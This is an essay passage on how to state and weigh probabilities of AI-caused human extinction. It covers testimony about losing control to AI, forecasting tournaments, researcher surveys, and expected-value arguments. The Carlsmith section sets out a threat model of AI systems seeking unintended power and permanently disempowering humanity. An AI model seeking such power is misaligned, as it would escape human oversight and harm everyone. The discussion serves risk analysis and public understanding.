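On 5 October 2026 Coxon gave evidence to the New York City Council. He said that, on the current path, he thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", and that "it could end in human extinction". The Next Web's *At NYC’s AI hearing, ex-lab insiders warn humanity may lose control* (2026) and The Indian Express quote the sentence identically. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*, in The Wall Street Journal, has "AI" instead of "these AIs" but otherwise matches, so there is little doubt about what Coxon said.

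Coxon's sentence is more careful than his post because it includes a condition ("on the current path"), presents the claim as his own view ("I think") and gives separate likelihoods for loss of control and extinction. He put loss of control at more than 50%, but said only that extinction could follow. That is compatible with very different risks of extinction. With a 60% chance of losing control, the risk of extinction would be 6% if extinction followed in one case out of ten, and 54% if it followed in nine out of ten. He left out the date, which his post had included.

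Boursorama (2026), a French financial site, kept most of this in translation. It includes the condition that the industry stays on its present course, and describes extinction as "possible". But it calls loss of control "plus probable" (more likely) and omits what the original compared it with.

*Former Anthropic employee speaks about the threat of extinction*, from the Azerbaijani site 1news.az, changed far more, presenting both likelihoods as certainties. It reports Coxon as saying that the development of the technology "will lead to a loss of control over AI" and then to the death of humanity. The site cites the Russian news agency RIA Novosti, so the change may have happened before the story reached it.

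Leaving the condition "on the current path" out of the retelling did at least as much damage, because it removed the council's reason to act. Coxon urged the companies to slow down so that researchers could learn to control their models, which makes sense only if the outcome depends on the path the companies take. If AI development will kill everyone whatever path they take, slowing down would only delay the deaths.

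Some reports weakened the testimony. In The Next Web's headline and opening sentence, the researchers warn that humanity "may" lose control. "May" could describe a 5% chance, but Coxon had said that loss of control was more likely than not. The article gives the full quotation directly afterward. BKReader's headline, *AI Could ‘End in Human Extinction’*, kept "could" but dropped the condition, the speaker and the loss of control that was expected to come first.

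Another witness, the former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner, puts the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". Comparing this with Hubinger's 10% doesn't show which of them is more pessimistic, because a takeover might leave people alive and Turner's figure, as quoted, has no date.

### How readers interpret likelihood words

Coxon's "more likely than not" also appears in IPCC reports, where it is defined as a probability of more than 50%. On the panel's scale, "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%, while "unlikely" means at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. Most readers don't know these definitions, so they can't convert the words back into numbers.

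In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), the psychologists David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested how readers interpret the panel's likelihood scale. They gave 223 people sentences from the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability each likelihood word conveyed. Some participants saw only the words, some could also look at the panel's conversion table, and others read sentences with the numerical range printed next to the word.

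People took "very likely" to mean something less likely than the panel intended, and "very unlikely" to mean something more likely. People who could consult the table made the same error. Interpretations also varied with people's opinions about climate change.

Budescu, Por, Broomell and Michael Smithson repeated the test on a much larger scale in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), with 10,792 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. They found the same pull towards 50%. Printing the range beside the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought answers closer to the official meanings and helped people tell the terms apart, but many answers still fell outside the printed range.

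The scale may partly explain why answers moved towards the middle. The official range for "very unlikely" is 0 to 10%, so a careless answer can land up to 90 points above the range but can't fall below it. Even random errors would therefore raise the average. The scale doesn't explain why the printed numbers helped, because both groups answered on the same one. The case for printing the numbers is therefore stronger than the case for any particular theory of how people misread the words. However, the sentences were about climate, and people may react differently to a sentence about everyone dying.

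If they react in the same way, a speaker who calls extinction "very unlikely" without giving a number will tend to sound more alarming than intended, and one who calls a severe but smaller disaster "very likely" will tend to sound less alarming than intended. Words are also too coarse for rare dangers. The bottom category on the IPCC's scale, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%. It would apply both to a one in 200 chance of extinction, which would alarm almost anyone, and to a one in a billion chance. Coxon used "could" for extinction in both of his statements, and that word isn't on the scale.

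Printing a number beside the word therefore helps, at least to convey what the speaker believes. Whether such a number means anything without past cases to count is a harder question.

### Two sentences rewritten

Chen's headline, "10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon", overclaims. Here is a version that Hubinger's posts would support:

> Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gives future AI a more than 10% chance of killing all humans by September 2036.

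The word "future" preserves his remark that today's models pose little risk, and the calendar date can't be confused with the decade in anyone else's forecast. The word order also makes the sentence harder to misquote. If someone cuts off the beginning, "a more than 10% chance of killing all humans by September 2036" still gives the outcome, the likelihood and the period. If someone quotes only the frightening part, they are left with "killing all humans", which isn't a claim. The sentence would be easier to misuse if it ended with "that AI will kill all humans by September 2036", because those words could be quoted alone as an unqualified prediction.

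For an underclaimed sentence, Coxon himself provides an example. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes him telling CNN, "Right now there's no risk of extinction." He went on to explain that current models aren't intelligent enough to outsmart humanity to that degree, and that his fear was about systems that improve themselves. But the first sentence is short and complete, so anyone who wants to dismiss his warning can quote it alone. A sturdier version would be:

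> I think the AI that companies are racing to build could kill everyone by 2030, which today's models can't do.

The reassurance now depends grammatically on the warning, so nobody can quote it alone. The condition is in the subject of the sentence, because the danger comes from "the AI that companies are racing to build", and that AI may never exist if they stop racing. The date comes from Coxon's original post, where he gave it as his colleagues' belief, so he would have to confirm that he shares it. He would also have to supply the likelihood, because "could" is the only word he has used in these statements for the chance of extinction. An editor who replaced it with a number would be repeating Chen's mistake.

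## Giving a probability and saying how far to trust it

Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is one person's judgement, posted without a calculation. Most published probabilities of human extinction are also judgements. There are no past human extinctions to count, so researchers ask people how likely they think one is and report the median answer, called an elicited estimate. Other writers split the route to disaster into steps, guess the chance of each and multiply. For a few dangers in physics, researchers can calculate the probability from known laws, though they may make a mistake.

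### A tournament of forecasters

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the largest forecasting tournament on the subject, with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events up to two years ahead. The others were experts on AI, nuclear war, biology and related subjects.

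Participants first gave their own forecasts. They then argued in online teams, at first only with people of their own type, and the organisers paid prizes for good written explanations. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that most participants spent dozens of hours on the exercise. It treats the results as the gold standard for estimating the risk of biological catastrophes but accepts that they may be wrong.

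Rewarding accuracy was harder, because the organisers could not wait until 2100 to see who was right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had already identified this slow feedback as a basic obstacle in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and rewarded those who came closest. Rose Hadshar reports, in a post written with the institute, some evidence that people who do well at this also forecast better over short periods, but nobody knows whether that holds over decades. The superforecasters scored higher mainly because they were good at predicting one another. They are a small group who often discuss forecasts together, so this may only show that they know their colleagues' opinions.

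The tournament counted it as a catastrophe if more than a tenth of humanity died within five years, and as extinction if fewer than 5,000 people survived. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 from all causes together and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. (Half of a group answers below its median and half above.) The two groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI:

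| AI causes | By | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The Irish Times attributed the 0.38% to superforecasters and other experts together, but it is the superforecasters' figure alone. The AI experts' median was eight times as high, and their median for extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters' median for that date.

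Most of the disagreement between the superforecasters and the AI experts seems to be about what happens after advanced AI exists, rather than when it arrives. After the tournament, the organisers asked some participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high. Only about twenty AI experts answered these questions.

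Four months of argument barely changed anyone's mind. In their peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed. Those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, where they could soon be proved wrong, and they overestimated how worried other people were. Some participants blame the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for a dozen mostly anonymous teammates to reply, and by then he had forgotten the subject.

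The sample was also unusual. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and existential risk is one of that movement's main priorities. Half of the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been more open than their colleagues to strange-sounding dangers. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. This could be because the dangers have common causes, or because some people generally expect the worst.

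### Checking the forecasts

The participants stopped updating their forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the forecasts reflect what they thought in 2022. Some of the shorter-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of 172.

Both groups underestimated AI. The superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI later achieved on four tests, and the experts had given 24.6%. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

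The rest of the evidence doesn't show that the superforecasters also underestimate the risk of extinction. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far too hopeful about clean hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Most individuals failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen. The same rule would be right about human extinction every time until extinction happened. The institute also found no relationship between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risk.

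The Forecasting Research Institute's newer surveys cover milder harm. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, members of a standing panel estimated in May and June 2026 the chance that, before the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, so this time the superforecasters were more worried. However, a single bad cyberattack could do that much damage, so someone could be certain of such an event and still think extinction impossible.

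### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project, uses a quicker method, sending questionnaires to people who publish AI research. In 2023 it invited about 20,000 of them, and thousands replied. According to its *FAQ*, it asked about extinction or similar outcomes in four wordings. The median answer was 5% for three wordings and 10% for the fourth.

Answers varied widely around the median of 5%. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. A journalist who writes that "AI researchers put the risk at 5%" leaves out that group, and another large group who think the risk is lower.

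Small changes in a question can matter more than the choice of expert. In the same survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked the similar-sounding question of when all occupations would be fully automatable, they put the even chance at 2116. Their estimates had also changed quickly, since a smaller survey a year earlier had put the first date at 2060.

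The tournament's organisers found a far larger effect when they asked the public about extinction. People who answered in odds, such as one in a thousand, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the institute's staff wrote under the announcement that the size of the effect had surprised everyone. He thought it would be smaller for experts, who already held considered views, and for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even a much smaller effect could be enormous. A reader suspected that the examples of very rare events given with the question had lowered the answers, so the odds format may not be the only cause.

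Refusals may also bias a survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he declined the 2023 invitation after reading the questions because many were written from the point of view of people who already feared extinction. AI Impacts responds that 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. This shows that few people quit partway, but the figure excludes people like Dietterich who never started.

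People who work on existential risk give much higher numbers. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from that field and from AI safety answered a survey before a meeting. Their median estimate for extinction or permanent human disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. They have probably thought about the question more than anyone else, but many also chose their careers because they considered the danger large. We can't tell from their answers how much of the 25% comes from knowledge and how much from this selection.

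### The objection that nobody can know

Estimates range from a fraction of 1% to 25%, which makes some people doubt the whole exercise. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses, and she writes in her book *Prophecy* that they "are all over the place because we are clueless". Some of the spread comes from comparing answers to different questions. The newspaper sets the superforecasters' 0.38% beside the 30.5% that nine expert forecasters gave in 2023, but the 30.5% was for a catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200, which is a less severe outcome over a period a century longer.

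Much of it would remain, and it does show that some of the forecasters are badly wrong, but not that all of them are. Véliz herself thinks the superforecasters are probably nearer the truth, and a completely clueless person couldn't make that judgement about likelihood.

Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" and complains that a percentage makes guesswork look like mathematics. A post on Talking Points Memo goes further, comparing the estimates to late-night student talk and adding that most AI insiders who expect extinction know little about the fields it would have to come from. The complaint about expertise seems fair when an AI engineer predicts a plague. The post recommends the AI critic Gary Marcus, but the remarks it quotes from him are milder. He thinks Coxon is wrong about timing and exaggerates what AI will soon do,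 though he finds Coxon's account of the companies plausible.

Cremer and Kemp make the most careful case against giving numbers. They accept that subjective judgement will always play some part in assessing unseen dangers, but they worry that numbers give lay readers a sense of scientific authority that the method can't support. They doubt that anyone could check Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, and they point out that newspapers repeatedly report his figure as the chance of extinction alone.

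The critics are right that these numbers lack the support insurers have for theirs, and that a figure such as 2.13% looks more exact than anyone's knowledge of 2100 could be. But people still have to decide what to do, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers often have to use imprecise, disputed probabilities drawn from experts' judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. The paper compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers, who also had no large statistical trials to rely on, had warned against the launch.

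A rough calculation shows how a decision can contain a number that nobody has stated. Suppose that a government could halve the chance of extinction from some technology, for a sum that would save 40,000 lives if it went to hospitals. With eight billion people alive, and *p* as the chance of extinction without the measure, the average number of lives saved is

*p* × 0.5 × 8,000,000,000.

This is more than 40,000 if *p* is above one in 100,000. A government that rejects the measure because the risk can't be quantified is acting as though *p* were below that, unless it doubts the measure would work or has another objection.

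The difference between 0.38% and 3% doesn't matter in this case, because both are far above one in 100,000. If the measure cost as much as saving 50 million lives, the superforecasters' figure would count against it and the AI experts' figure in favour. Roughly this point was missing when Morgan Dwyer told the New York council that 1%, 10% and 20% were all unacceptable. She may be right that precautions are warranted at any of those levels, but how much to give up for them can depend on which number is closer to the truth.

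None of this makes any published estimate accurate. A government whose decision already relies on an unstated probability would still be foolish to replace it with the first published estimate it finds. Cremer and Kemp suggest a simple plausibility test to screen out fanciful dangers before anyone multiplies probabilities by stakes. That would help, although whoever applies the test still has to decide how unlikely a danger must be to be screened out.

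Explaining the reasons behind an estimate is probably more useful than arguing over the number. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to extract the reasoning from Lex Fridman podcast interviews. On existential risk from AI, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The two camps disagreed mainly about forecasts and what causes what, rather than values. For instance, the optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but differ over how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. One podcast's guests are a narrow sample, but if the finding holds more widely, people who disagree should compare the steps of their arguments.

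### Carlsmith's six steps

In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. On this route, AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have. The first four steps, which Hadshar lists, lead to very large damage, and the last two lead from there to catastrophe. The percentage for each step assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

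1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced abilities that can make plans and understand their strategic situation: 65%.
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them: 80%.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to use anyway: 40%.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and cause, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage: 65%.
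5. This grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity: 40%.
6. The loss of power amounts to an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5.1%,

which Carlsmith rounded to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

Small changes to the steps can double the result. Raising every step by ten percentage points (five for the last one, which can't exceed 100%) gives 12.7%, and lowering every step by ten gives 1.6%. Few people could say whether step 3 deserves 40% or 50%, so a reader of the original figures might reasonably take away "somewhere between 1% and 15%" rather than 5%.

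Some critics think that multiplying the probabilities of many steps usually makes a danger look too small. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who believes the danger from AI is far greater than Carlsmith does, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People dislike giving probabilities close to 100%, and the resulting underestimate grows with each step. If six steps each deserve 95%, their combined probability is 74%, but a writer who puts each at 80% gets 26%.

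Readers can also forget that each step assumes the ones before it. By step 5 of Carlsmith's chain, AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. A reader who is still picturing today's chatbots will choose a number that is too low. However, the damage might also frighten governments into acting, which is a reason to choose a lower number. The chain leaves out other risks from AI, such as a person using it to design a weapon, so the total risk must be at least as high as the product of the chain's probabilities.

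These are good warnings, but they don't prove that Carlsmith's 5% was too low. He gave his last step 95%, so he was willing to assign high probabilities. The bias reverses if an author lists everything that has to go right, as Kemp and colleagues did with their five climate layers, because small doubts about each step then add up to a larger risk of disaster. An author could list both what disaster requires and what safety requires, and estimate the probability of each outcome. If the two probabilities don't add up to about 100%, at least one list contains a mistake.

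The chain is most useful for showing where people disagree. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's estimates for every step except the third, and gives that one 5%, gets a total of about 0.6%. That person and Carlsmith can then discuss how hard it is to build AI that doesn't seek power, which engineers can study, instead of whether the end of the world feels likely.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

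Carlsmith's product is correct only if his list of steps describes the danger well. The same weakness can matter much more in calculations that show a danger to be tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report in which scientists put the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the chance of catastrophe if the scientists' argument is sound.

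Call the catastrophe X, and let A mean "the argument is sound". Either A is true or it isn't, so the catastrophe can happen in two ways, and the total probability is the sum of both:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The vertical bar means "if". P(X | A) is the one in a billion from the report. Suppose that the argument looks very solid, with only one chance in a thousand of a serious flaw, and that even if it is flawed the catastrophe has only one chance in a thousand of happening. Then

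P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001.

The total is one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the second term of the sum. If the catastrophe did happen, the scientists would almost certainly have made a mistake.

Assuming a one-in-a-thousand chance that an argument is flawed is generous to the argument. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospitals get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2% of the cases that researchers have checked, even though lives depend on it. One safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York, needed around 30 steps to show that the machine would not destroy the Earth. If each step had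 a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far above the argument's estimate of the risk, which was less than two in a billion per year.

After the accelerator had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom did find a flaw in its safety case. The case relied on the fact that natural cosmic-ray collisions have not destroyed the Earth or the stars we see. But people can only observe this from places that have survived, so it is weaker evidence than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected calculation put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

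A flawed argument for safety doesn't mean that disaster is likely, and P(X | not A) is the hardest number in the formula to choose. Finding a mistake in a proof of safety roughly returns people to what they believed before they read it. For a danger with a plausible mechanism, that might be a probability of one in a thousand. For something silly, like destroying the world by dropping a pencil, the probability would be so small that the correction hardly matters. Anyone who puts one in a thousand into the formula without giving a reason can make any harmless activity look alarming.

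A second safety argument helps if it is independent of the first. Suppose that each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, that either one, if sound, limits the risk to one in a billion, and that the risk is one in a thousand if neither is sound. The chance that both are flawed is one in a million, so adding the second argument cuts the total risk from about one in a million to about two in a billion. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider works roughly this way. Its first argument is that, according to several theories, any tiny black hole would evaporate at once. Its second is that, even if those theories are all wrong, the survival of dense stars shows that black holes could not grow fast enough to matter. Arguments made by the same people using the same textbooks are less independent than the calculation assumes.

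The correction lowers alarming estimates too. Suppose that someone has an argument for a 50% chance of extinction. A listener thinks there is a 20% chance that the argument is sound, and would put the risk at 1% if it isn't. For the listener,

P(X) = 0.50 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.80 = 10.8%.

The risk has fallen by more than three quarters, but 10.8% is still very high. A critic who shows that an argument for doom is probably wrong gives a good reason to reject its estimate. To show that the danger is negligible, the critic would have to show that the argument is almost certainly wrong and explain why the risk is low if it is.

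The formula applies to a probability produced by a particular argument. If a forecaster says 3% after considering every way of being mistaken, that 3% already includes model error, and correcting it again counts the same doubt twice. It therefore helps to know what a forecaster has included. The superforecasters gave AI one chance in a million of causing extinction by 2030. Their poor forecasts of AI progress are a reason to raise that number if they reached it by assuming that AI would improve slowly, but a weaker reason if they had already allowed for faster progress.

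### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

Physicists on the atomic bomb project had to decide how far to trust such a calculation. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recounts how, in 1942, they asked whether an atomic explosion could get hot enough to start a nuclear reaction that would spread through the air. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others compared the energy such reactions would release with the energy the atmosphere would lose. They found that the losses would always be greater, so the reaction would die out. The first test went ahead three years later.

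In the formula's terms, the physicists had shown that P(X | A) was practically zero. The remaining risk was the chance that they had made a mistake, times the chance of ignition if they had. To use invented numbers, if someone in 1945 had put both at one in a hundred, the result would have been a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone on Earth. When Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the calculation in 1946, they concluded that ignition was not to be expected, but added that further work was highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory basis in experiments.

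The argument was sound, but excellent physicists in the same weapons programme made a serious mistake in another calculation, where errors could kill. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that its designers expected to explode with the force of 4 to 8 million tonnes of TNT. It reached 15 million, spread fallout over inhabited islands and fatally irradiated a Japanese fisherman. Ord and colleagues explain that the designers understood the theory well enough, but their model left out the part played by one form of lithium, which supplied most of the energy.

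Homeland Security Newswire uses the 1942 episode to argue that people who warn of disaster from AI should produce extraordinary evidence. The scientists set a good example by investigating the fear instead of spreading or mocking it. But they were looking for proof that the explosion would be safe, and the people who had raised the danger did not have to prove it first. They could also calculate using known laws of physics. Nobody can yet calculate whether a future AI system will seek power, so neither the people who fear it nor the people who dismiss it can offer evidence of that quality.

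### What to report

A range in a report on risk can mean several different things. The tournament's organisers published 95% confidence intervals for their medians, and a reader remarked that they seemed very narrow. They are narrow because they show only how much the median might have changed with a different sample of forecasters, not how unsure each forecaster was. A hundred people who copied the same guess from one another would produce an even narrower interval. A speaker who gives a range should say whether it shows disagreement among experts, one person's uncertainty, or sampling error.

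Like any warning, an estimate also needs a source, a date and a stated outcome. Confidence is harder to express, but it helps to explain what the number rests on and how much it might move. For extinction caused by AI, a speaker could say:

In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Nobody can check these judgements yet, and both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. My own range is 0.1% to 10%, and one good argument could move me a long way within it.

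The speaker has to be able to defend both ends of that range. The low end is close to the 0.09% given by the superforecasters who were best at predicting other people's answers. For the high end, the speaker can cite the large share of AI researchers who gave at least 10% in 2023, but should mention that the question they were asked also covered outcomes short of extinction. It is fine to round 0.38% to 0.4%, because nobody knows the risk precisely enough for the difference to matter.

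People give such different answers in odds and in percentages that it is safer to use both, as in "3%, or about one in 33". A speaker with time for only one sentence can still include the disagreement among forecasters by saying, "Estimates from a 2022 tournament run from about 0.4% to 3%, depending on the group of forecasters."

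## Explaining why an unlikely outcome still matters

A 0.4% or 3% chance of extinction means that extinction probably won't happen, and some listeners will stop worrying when they hear that. Explaining how much is at stake is a more honest response than raising the number, though raising it may be tempting. Speakers usually explain the stakes by multiplying the small probability by the enormous loss, but that calculation is easy to get wrong, and people can use it to justify almost anything.

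### Eight million lives

In the summer of 2026 Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety. He is now setting up a Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Timothy Gowers, an earlier medalist, agreed to join its advisory panel, although he is not an expert on AI safety and doesn't know how worried to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) briefly justifies the project by arguing that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million.

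About 8.3 billion people are alive, so the sum is

0.001 × 8,300,000,000 = 8,300,000.

The figure of eight million expected lives saved is right only if "0.1%" means a tenth of a percentage point, such as a fall from 3% to 2.9%. It could also mean a thousandth of the existing risk, such as a fall from 3% to 2.997%. The expected number of lives saved would then be about 249,000, or about 32,000 if the risk started at the superforecasters' 0.38%. Gowers must mean percentage points, because the other reading would give far fewer than eight million. Giving the risk before and after, as in "from 3% to 2.9%", avoids the ambiguity.

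Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves the same number of lives whether it starts at 3% or 30%, which is useful when nobody agrees on the starting figure. But the starting figure still determines what share of the risk the mathematicians have to remove. They need to remove a hundredth of it if the risk is 10%, but more than a quarter if it is 0.38%. Someone who thinks the risk is below 0.1% has to reject the example, because the cut would be larger than the whole risk.

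Gowers says "if mathematicians can", but gives no reason to think they can achieve a cut of that size. Tsimerman expects that an international treaty to slow AI development would do far more than better mathematical theory, especially in the short term. If the institute has one chance in a hundred of achieving the 0.1-point cut and otherwise achieves nothing, the expected number of lives saved falls to 83,000. That would still be a remarkable result for a group of mathematicians, but an audience should be told that both the size of the cut and the chance of achieving it are guesses.

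### Counting only people alive today

Gowers's sum counts only people who already exist. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, do the same in much more detail for the United States government. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Combining Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war), they get a 17% risk of such a catastrophe, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk stays constant. The world will have fewer than nine billion people over the next decade, so the average American's chance of dying this way by the end of it is at least

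5/9 × 1.85% ≈ 1%,

which is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They then estimate that a package of precautions would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The package includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens, measures against nuclear war, and research on AI safety.

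To compare lives with dollars, they use the value of a statistical life, which economists work out from what people will pay for slightly more safety. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. That is the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses. A 0.1-point cut in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points, which gives

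0.00055 × 330,000,000 = 181,500 lives,

181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion.

Government accountants value a future benefit less than an immediate one. Shulman and Thornley assume that the whole benefit arrives after ten years and discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today. The package is therefore worth its cost to them even if benefits to everyone else are ignored.

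The weak point is the assumed 0.1-point cut in risk. Shulman and Thornley argue that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of the worlds that fit our present evidence, which they call a low bar. It probably is if their estimate of the risk is right, because the package would then need to remove only about a twentieth of the danger. But under their cautious assumptions, a cut of only 0.05 points would bring a benefit of $323 billion, and the package would fail the test. They think 0.5 points is more realistic. With that figure, a higher value per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or twenty times the cost. The result therefore depends heavily on how well the precautions would work, which nobody has measured.

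A listener can accept a strong argument for pandemic prevention without having any opinion about human extinction. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad comes about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the proposed prevention measures would cost.

The economist Charles Jones applies the same approach to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He points out that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over twenty years, that amount could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, if the spending worked. In most of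 the scenarios Jones modelled, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified even with no value placed on future generations.

The lower figure is safer to quote. Economists usually estimate the value of a life from risks of around one in 10,000, and few people could pay a hundred times as much to avoid a risk a hundred times as large. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari (2023) praised an earlier version of the work for its boldness but noted the huge uncertainty about its parameters. Jones seems to agree, since Gilson (2026) quotes him saying he can't tell anyone exactly what the right number is.

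To accept either calculation, a listener has to believe that the risk is well above zero, that the money would reduce it, and that governments may put a price on safety, as they already do for roads. Neither calculation depends on a view about people who haven't been born.

### Counting everyone who might live later

Others think a count of the dead leaves out most of what extinction would destroy. According to The New York Review of Books, the writer Jonathan Schell and the astronomer Carl Sagan both made this point in the early 1980s while warning about nuclear war.

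In a 1984 thought experiment, which Bostrom quotes in his 2013 paper, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he believed most people would disagree. His reason was that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so if people survive, nearly all of its history may still be to come.

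Bostrom turns this into a number. If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time, for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, then

1,000,000,000 × 1,000,000,000 ÷ 100 = 10¹⁶ lives.

He then supposes that someone reduces existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or one in 100 million. In expectation, that would save 83 lives if we count only people now alive, or 100 million if we count everyone who might live on Earth.

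Listeners have to accept much more to reach the larger figure. Bostrom explicitly assumes that a life normally has positive value, that the values of separate lives add up, and that it makes no difference when a life takes place or whether the person already exists. Many people reject the last assumption. They want everyone who exists to live well, but they don't think anyone loses out by never being born.

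The sum also assumes that if humanity survives the present danger, it will survive later ones too. If every century carried the one in six risk that Ord estimates for the next hundred years, then after surviving this century humanity would on average survive only five more, far fewer than the ten million in Bostrom's calculation. The argument therefore works best for someone who thinks the risk is high now and will later become very low, and a speaker who uses it should say so.

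Ord's argument in *The Precipice* also relies on the future, though he allows that considerations about the past can make extinction especially bad too. Those considerations may appeal to people who care little about hypothetical descendants but would hate to be the generation that lost everything their ancestors had built.

### When almost any cost looks acceptable

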